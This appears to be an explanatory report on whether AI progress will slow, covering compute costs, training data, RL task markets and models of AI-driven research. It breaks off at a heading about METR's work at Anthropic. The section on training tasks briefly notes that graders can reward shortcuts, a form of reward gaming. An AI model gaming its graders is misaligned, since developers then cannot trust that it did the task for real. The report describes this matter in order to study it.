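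Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They project that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is further from one month, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. When they allowed for the flattening at the top of their data, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

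These dates now look too late, because the forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time and METR has since measured about half that. The faster growth is also a problem for the model. At a slope of 0.45, a four-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold, when estimates put it at around threefold. Either algorithms have improved much faster than those estimates suggest, or the horizon has grown for reasons that training compute doesn't capture.

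*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will speed up its own development, which could offset more of it.

### A one-time shift to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may explain some of the gap. It used only a small fraction of training compute when reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips.

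Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows 50-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, it can grow no faster than the total. If ability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, the yearly gain then drops by 59%, even though total compute is still growing fivefold a year.

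If the rapid growth from 2024 to 2026 was a catch-up of this kind, the doubling time should return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. The timing of the earlier acceleration fits this explanation, but the slowdown hasn't appeared in the capabilities index up to September 2026 or in the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new tasks in November. It could still come, because outsiders don't know how close reinforcement learning is to its maximum share. Growth would continue even after a slowdown. Task length would grow from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year in 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the recent rate or a little over three years at seven months per doubling.

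Ord argues, more pessimistically, that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. The argument relies on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to think about each answer, known as inference compute. A hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

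Measured in logits, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute produced half as large a gain as inference did. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. If the gains are measured in percentage points instead, the same readings give a factor of about 4,000.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts contain few points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. The returns also depend on the training method. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same multiplication of compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a poor guide to later models. Epoch AI still agrees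 that more inference is often the more efficient option for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can only partly substitute for each other. Reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that they couldn't solve before with any amount of thinking, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning and more actions. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time a model uses it.

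### Whether agents are becoming unaffordable

A time horizon could keep doubling while the cost of reaching it rose even faster. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord checked this by calculating each agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task divided by the time a person takes to do the same task. If running an agent costs $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, however quickly the agent works.

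Ord used a METR chart of how several models' horizons grew as they spent more on each task to find each model's lowest hourly cost. This ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for human engineers. The hourly cost rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. It rose from 40 cents to $13 for Grok 4, and from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks for GPT-5. For o3, it reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half, half of which the model failed.

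Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending on inference. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that its prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high, and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to compare the cost of AI directly with the cost of human work, and reached the opposite conclusion. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% horizon had not increased across successive frontier models. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. When Redwood counted only runs that cost at most 1/32 of the human cost ($3.75 per hour of human work, if a person costs $120 an hour), the horizon still doubled about every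 three months.

This is stronger evidence than Ord's because it tests whether the trend survives a limit on spending. If high spending had driven the trend, a strict limit should have slowed it markedly. Redwood Research's post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why rising bills can be misleading. An employer pays a person eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so an AI bill that is eight times larger does not mean AI has become less competitive. AI would be less competitive only if it cost more for the same amount of work.

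Even if the newest systems became more expensive relative to people, their prices might soon fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) to score about 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for about the same score in December. It cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds. If costs fall 10-fold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. If they fall 5-fold a year, a job that costs ten times too much becomes affordable after about 17 months.

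A persistent rise in first-release costs would matter more than costs that are high but steady. Suppose the cost of the newest capability, relative to the price of human work, triples each year, while the cost of each existing capability falls 10-fold a year. Each year's new capabilities would then take almost half a year longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable capability would still grow exponentially, but at 68% of the pace at the frontier.

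Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that costs will keep falling so fast. Much of the fall comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and models below some size may not work as general agents. Models trained this way also tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations, so benchmark scores may overstate how cheap a real capability has become.

### Cheaper models and a dearer frontier

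The price of a fixed capability and the price of the best available capability can move in opposite directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the price per token. It then regressed the logarithm of this cost on score and date, so that the date's coefficient gave the price change at a constant score.

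Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on the AIME questions. The estimated fall on SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall. The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of a given amount of inference falls 10-fold but the next record takes 100 times as much inference, that record costs 10 times as much as the last one.

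To separate the effect of better algorithms from other causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the price of running these close to cost. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall in price to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues derived a similar rate of 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, but with a very wide uncertainty interval.

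They also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost per test. On GPQA Diamond, the models with the best combinations of price and score gained 1.3 logits a year, but only 0.68 with cost held constant, so roughly half the progress accompanied higher spending. Holding cost constant reduced the rate much less in mathematics (from 2.6 to 2.2) and coding (from 1.1 to 0.89). It made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven are too few for a reliable comparison. Higher spending therefore explains part of the progress on some tests, but not most of the progress on the checkable tasks where AI has improved fastest.

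Other estimates of the fall in price differ widely.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score on AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks at a given level | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
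| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the outlier. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, built from benchmark results much as the Epoch Capabilities Index is. Individual models hardly got cheaper. The price index fell because new models offered more capability at a similar price, and half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. From January to July 2026, the price index didn't fall.

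Much of the difference comes from what the estimates measure. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas the others follow the cheapest way to reach a given level of capability. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Zhu counts the price per token, so he misses savings from models that need fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example.

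Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. In August 2026, the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that this price had stopped falling. Zhu withdrew the claim in the November version because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the sample included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

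Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall in price also depends on how far apart the capability scale places models. Removing six benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data barely changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the estimated fall by more than half in two of the three versions of the analysis.

If list prices and the cost per task both stopped falling during 2026, that would weaken the argument that high inference costs are temporary. Seven months of data are too few to establish a stall, because prices previously fell in jumps several months apart.

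### Money for more compute

Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending, because companies use many more of them. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), a summary of research on coding agents, reports that an agentic task takes about 1,000 times as many tokens as a coding question in a chat. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. AI companies can use the revenue from this demand to buy compute, but the expense gives their customers a reason to limit use, as Uber has since done.

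The largest cloud companies expected to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and even that was not enough to meet demand. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and ran at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's is growing threefold a year, and Epoch AI says the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If both companies kept up these growth rates for three years, Anthropic would spend about $2.6 trillion a year and OpenAI $1.4 trillion, together four times what the whole industry now invests. Growth at these rates is therefore unlikely to last until the end of the decade, unless revenue grows to a scale no company has come near.

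Financing has not yet limited the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The senior lenders with that protection receive 5.75% interest on most of their money, and those without it receive 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion went to five data centres, with similar support from Google.

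Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Some investors lent without a guarantee, which is good evidence for deals of this size but weaker evidence for much larger ones. The same partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which at these prices would take around $900 billion of debt. The guarantors are also suppliers that profit from the buildout, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors together. Anthropic's revenue had risen to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which makes larger loans easier to justify. If AI capabilities grew more slowly, revenue could slow too, which would make those loans harder to get.

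### Chips, memory and power

The physical limits are how fast factories can make chips and memory, and how fast developers can connect data centres to electricity. More money raises these limits only after a delay. A company that wants a data centre next year needs a site that already has a large power connection, permits, and equipment on order. Anthropic worked with several developers at once partly because no single developer had enough of these sites.

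Chip supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Over a year, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

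Memory may limit how many AI agents can work at once. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A memory shortage would therefore restrict use of the best models long before it restricted AI use in general. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier access, but it also expects smaller models to match today's best soon. The shortage would limit how much work AI does more than how capable it becomes, although companies also need the same chips for training and experiments.

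The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a time, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI. If they held a quarter of the world's AI compute and their share grew fourfold a year in absolute terms while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would have all of it in a little over three years. Their compute could then grow only 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, capability would improve at 83% of its former pace. If efficiency depends on compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, capability would improve at 69% of that pace.

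## Whether training data will run short

More chips are of limited use to a company without new data to train its models on. Scaling laws imply that in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training set should grow with the square root of compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. At those rates, the amount of text needed doubles every year, far outpacing the supply.

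### Counting the text

The best-known forecast of when the text will run out is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Assuming roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each number, it estimates that the index holds 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on, but models can train on the same text several times, so the paper multiplies what remains by up to five. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

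When Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast, the largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in a little under four years. Their median date for reaching it was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A tenfold error in the estimate of the stock would move the date by only 2.6 years. Companies also often train a smaller model on more text than the scaling laws recommend, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner.

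### How the forecast has fared

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, Epoch AI projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. It moved the date to 2028 after finding that carefully filtered web pages train models better than books and scientific papers, which made the stock five times larger, and that training on the same text more than once added a further factor of two to five. Together that is 10 to 25 times as much text, or about three years of growth in demand. The first forecast failed because Epoch AI was wrong about which text is usable, and the 2028 date could fail for the same reason.

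Outsiders can't check the newer forecast directly, because developers of leading models such as GPT-4 haven't published the size of their training sets. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose as fast in the year to September 2026 as in the year before, so a shortage of text had not visibly slowed the best models by then. But much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't require more text, and the forecast interval had just begun.

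Companies can't use everything that Google indexes. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, and that Reddit sells access to its discussions for about $60 million a year. Even so, losing half the stock of text would bring exhaustion forward by only about ten months. Much less text is available in languages other than English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. That share of the 510 trillion tokens would be less than 7 trillion, under half of what Meta used for its Llama 3 model in 2024.

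More human text would not help for long either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on private messages and text from closed platforms such as Facebook would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, and it would seriously harm privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Reading the same text again

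Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. One of their largest models went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. With more passes, the value of each repetition fell, and they fitted this formula:

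effective text = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The table applies the formula and converts the gain into years of demand growth at 2.4-fold a year.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original | 1.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 2.7 |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 3.1 |
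| Unlimited | 16 times | 3.2 |

The 2028 forecast already assumes some repetition, so repeating the text more times could delay the shortage by one or two years at most. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training text helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language.

### Using compute in place of text

Kim and colleagues found that the formula overestimates the benefit of repeating data, because it assumes repetition never does harm. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and saw them get worse after too many passes. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text.

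Two remedies worked: a penalty on large parameter values up to 30 times stronger than usual, and an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers extrapolated that with unlimited compute, the gain would be 5.17 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model on the output of an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

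This method saves text but uses far more compute. Each of the five models was 140 times larger than scaling laws recommend for 200 million tokens. If each went through the text at least eight times, training all five took over 5,000 times the compute of an ordinary run on that text. If companies' compute grows fourfold a year, they would need about six years to increase it that much. The experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than leading models use, and only an extrapolation suggests that the gain persists at larger scales.

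In mathematics the saving looked larger. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, about half of the improvement on the small set came from better settings and from repeating the data. The model trained on the full set had neither advantage, so the comparison overstates how much ensembles contribute.

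### When generated text helps

AI models can produce almost any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. But when researchers repeatedly train models on unselected output from earlier models, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which is called model collapse.

Keeping human text in the training data can prevent this. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, then trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model clearly outperformed the first. Since the first model had seen only the original text, it could not have supplied new facts, so the second must have learned more from the same material.

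Training on generated text can take a model beyond its source material if a reliable checker filters that text. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems. A perfect checker removes all the wrong solutions, so the model can learn from data far better than its average output. If the checker instead accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions along with all the correct ones, 71% of the accepted solutions are correct. On harder problems that the model solves only 1% of the time, the same checker yields a set that is only 9% correct. Checkers therefore have to improve as the problems get harder.

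Synthetic data is easy to check in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether synthetic data would be as useful in fields where it is harder to check.

### The market for training tasks

Reinforcement learning also depends on checking, and as companies have expanded it, the scarce input has shifted from text to tasks that a program can grade reliably. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, and usually needs an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program.

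The hard part of creating a task is writing its grader. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on agents that operate computers, requires every grader to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a reference solution. A grader can meet both conditions and still reward a shortcut. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of a task.

Tasks also stop being useful for training as a model improves. Training compares many attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding tasks once it succeeds about 70% of the time. A better model therefore needs new, harder tasks, whereas it can be trained on old text again.

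Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simulated website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and one interviewee put a good copy of the workplace chat program Slack at around $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computing time adds $2,400 per task, assuming five training runs with 64 attempts each, 500,000 tokens per attempt, and a price of $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells training tasks and uses this figure to argue that companies should buy expensive ones.

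Money is not yet the main limit. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would pay for half a million tasks at $2,000 each, but it is only about 2.5% of Anthropic's current annualized spending on compute, based on Epoch AI's figure. Interviewees said the bottleneck was maintaining quality while making more tasks, because suppliers have to manage many contractors and make sure the contractors aren't letting a chatbot do the work.

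### Why code is plentiful

Public software projects keep a record of every change, often with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. AI agents can turn these records into training environments with little human help. *GLM-5* (2026), a February report on the model of that name, describes more than 10,000 of these environments in nine programming languages. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes more than 100,000 in 12 languages, built after better tools raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%.

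Automated task creation is spreading to office software. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines existing environments into new tasks for about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or six cents at Mechanize's token price. But many candidates are unusable. *SCALECUA* (2026) generated more than 24,000 computer tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed filtering. In a sample of attempts, its graders agreed with human experts 82.5% of the time. Training on additional generated tasks still raised the model's score on a test of computer use from 64.6% to 68.7%, so imperfect tasks can be useful.

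Elsewhere, the obstacle is often that success is slow to appear. A software test gives a clear result within seconds, but a marketing plan takes months to succeed or fail. Luck also affects the plan's outcome, and nobody can repeat it dozens of times under the same market conditions.

In other fields, experts disagree about what counts as success, so a grader reflects the taste of whoever wrote its criteria. This happens even in programming. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better designed, and the tests don't measure design.

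Experts can sometimes turn their judgment into rules. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026) describes a project at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate at identifying patients' HER2 status, which matters for the choice of cancer treatment. A laboratory can quickly establish the correct HER2 status, but it is much harder to judge whether a course of treatment was the right one.

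### Does training on checkable tasks transfer?

A shortage of tasks in fields like these would matter little if practice in mathematics and code made models better at everything. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* using a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained copies of it in the same way, each on 5,000 prompts. One copy practised mathematics problems with an answer checker. Another practised open-ended chat with a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences to score answers. MATH500 tests mathematics, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests.

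| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Practising mathematics also improved chat performance, raising the AlpacaEval score 45% as much as chat training did and the Arena-Hard score 71% as much. Additional checkable questions didn't make up the remaining difference. Another model built on the same base, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the copy that practised only mathematics.

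The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of chat training, because the reward model and the open-ended tests both measure how appealing an answer is. It also used small models and short answers, so it provides little evidence about projects that take days. The results suggest that reward models can replace automatic marking where people recognise a good answer when they see one. They are less likely to help with a legal strategy or a research plan, where an appealing answer may be wrong and the mistake may not show for years.

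The evidence from larger models on whether training transfers between skills is also mixed. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most in fields where answers can be checked. Its successor, o3, could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other skills.

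### Which abilities a shortage would slow

A shortage of text would mainly affect what models learn from reading, such as specialist knowledge and less common languages. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training larger models on a fixed stock of text could still give companies the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off. They expected new methods to overcome the limit before then.

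Programming and mathematics are much less exposed to a data shortage, because new tasks can be generated automatically and computers can check the answers. Redwood Research argues that better training environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would continue the existing trend rather than speed it up. By the same reasoning, progress would slow if the quality of new tasks stopped rising.

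A data limit would therefore probably cause some abilities to level off long before others. METR's time horizon and much of the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on tasks that a program can grade, which have the most plentiful training data. Both could keep rising for years while models improved more slowly at work that depends on judgment.

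## Whether AI research is getting harder, and whether AI offsets it

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips or data, but finding them takes research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising substantially while output per researcher was falling sharply. Its best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

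AI companies can't multiply their staff forever either. But unlike chipmakers, they sell a product that can do some of the research. Whether AI progress slows therefore depends partly on how fast research gets harder and how fast AI adds to the research effort.

### More researchers for each doubling

Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

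If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity falls to an eighteenth of its old level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in the semiconductor industry at 6.8% a year. The pattern extends beyond the United States, according to the blog Nintil, which cites a 2020 follow-up that used the same method.

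Bloom and colleagues measured how much research effort each doubling takes, which is what matters for whether an exponential trend will last. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, which makes today's chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling will therefore add some 32 million times the density of an early chip, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a million-fold.

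Their example also shows that research can get much harder without progress slowing. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than 20 times, so each doubling of researchers came with about five doublings of density. At that ratio, AI companies could triple the efficiency of their methods every year by employing 25% more researchers annually, though the ratio in AI research may be much less favourable.

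### When AI does the research

Economists often describe this process with an equation of the kind used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of A = α · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β again sets how quickly progress gets harder. Whitfill and colleagues used the same form for algorithmic efficiency, with experimental compute as R.

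The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows r times as fast. Chip technology grew about 5 times as fast as research effort, so r was about 5 for chips.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the efficiency of AI methods then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if λ were 0.5 and the first doubling took four months.

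| Returns parameter | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 4 months | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| r = 1 | 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| r = 0.5 | 4 months | 5.7 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 16.0 |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would happen within 25 months. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow progress before then. If r is 0.5, technology keeps doubling indefinitely, but the fifth doubling takes four times as long as the first.

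When r is below 1, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, but progress can remain exponential if the number of chips keeps growing. With r at 0.5, the efficiency of AI methods would eventually grow as fast as the chip supply, which is twice as fast as it would grow if the AI researchers themselves never became more efficient.

The equation also implies that a one-time boost to research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI assistants quadruple a company's research effort overnight, and the effort then grows as before. With λ at 0.5, the rate of progress doubles at first, then drifts back to its old level because the company uses up the easy ideas sooner. If r is 1, efficiency ends up four times as high as it would have been, which is a lead of about 15 months for methods that improve threefold a year. The rate stays doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

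### Experiments and tasks that need people

Research takes more than thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* divides research effort into cognitive labour, C, and other inputs such as equipment, P:

R = C^γ · P^(1−γ)

It sets γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of spending on research and development in the United States. At that value, ten times as much cognitive labour with the same equipment gives five times as much research effort. For automated research to accelerate on its own, r would need to be above 1.4 instead of 1.

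This formula lets labour replace equipment without limit, which may be too optimistic for AI, where experiments need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is well above 1, but when σ is 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

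In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could plausibly speed up progress without more chips. Their alternative model accounted for the growing compute needs of frontier experiments and put σ at about 0, meaning that extra labour could barely make up for a lack of compute. If a company's research compute grows fourfold in a year, but a frontier-scale experiment also needs four times as much, the company can run no more of these experiments than before, however many researchers it has.

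Whitfill and Wu had limited data, particularly on research compute and wages, and do not claim to have settled which model is right. That depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that most past efficiency gains depended on scale supports the pessimistic model, because those gains would have looked smaller in small experiments. But AI researchers might get more out of each large experiment by choosing it better and finding bugs before it starts.

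*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines another possible bottleneck, tasks that only people can do. It treats the tasks in a research project as complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for too little of another. In the extreme case, each task has to wait for the one before. If people must do 20% of the work in that case, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

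Making AI more capable raises that limit because it leaves fewer tasks for people, but getting more AI research from the same compute does not. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the AI research input from each unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that need people by μ%. If μ is 1, doubling the level of technology cuts that share from 20% to 10%, and the maximum speed-up in the extreme case rises from fivefold to tenfold. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute, so it can't show whether those would stop an acceleration.

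### Estimating the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of influences. Each influence has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's strength.

Suppose that a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.6%, and that 1% more research output raises capability by 0.5%. The product is 0.3, so the original 1% gain leads to a further 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on, for a total of 1.43%. The product would have to reach 1 for each round of gains to be as large as the last.

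In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated from existing data that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be strengthening. Their paper lists measurements that AI companies could publish to improve the estimate.

They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, because AI systems could become much better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. A capabilities index might then accelerate while the amount of useful work AI does grows slowly.

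Some of the feedback is financial, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have accelerated as Anthropic's share increased, even if each company had kept growing at the same rate. Todd considers it crucial whether Anthropic can keep growing close to tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the revenue.

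### METR's investigation at Anthropic

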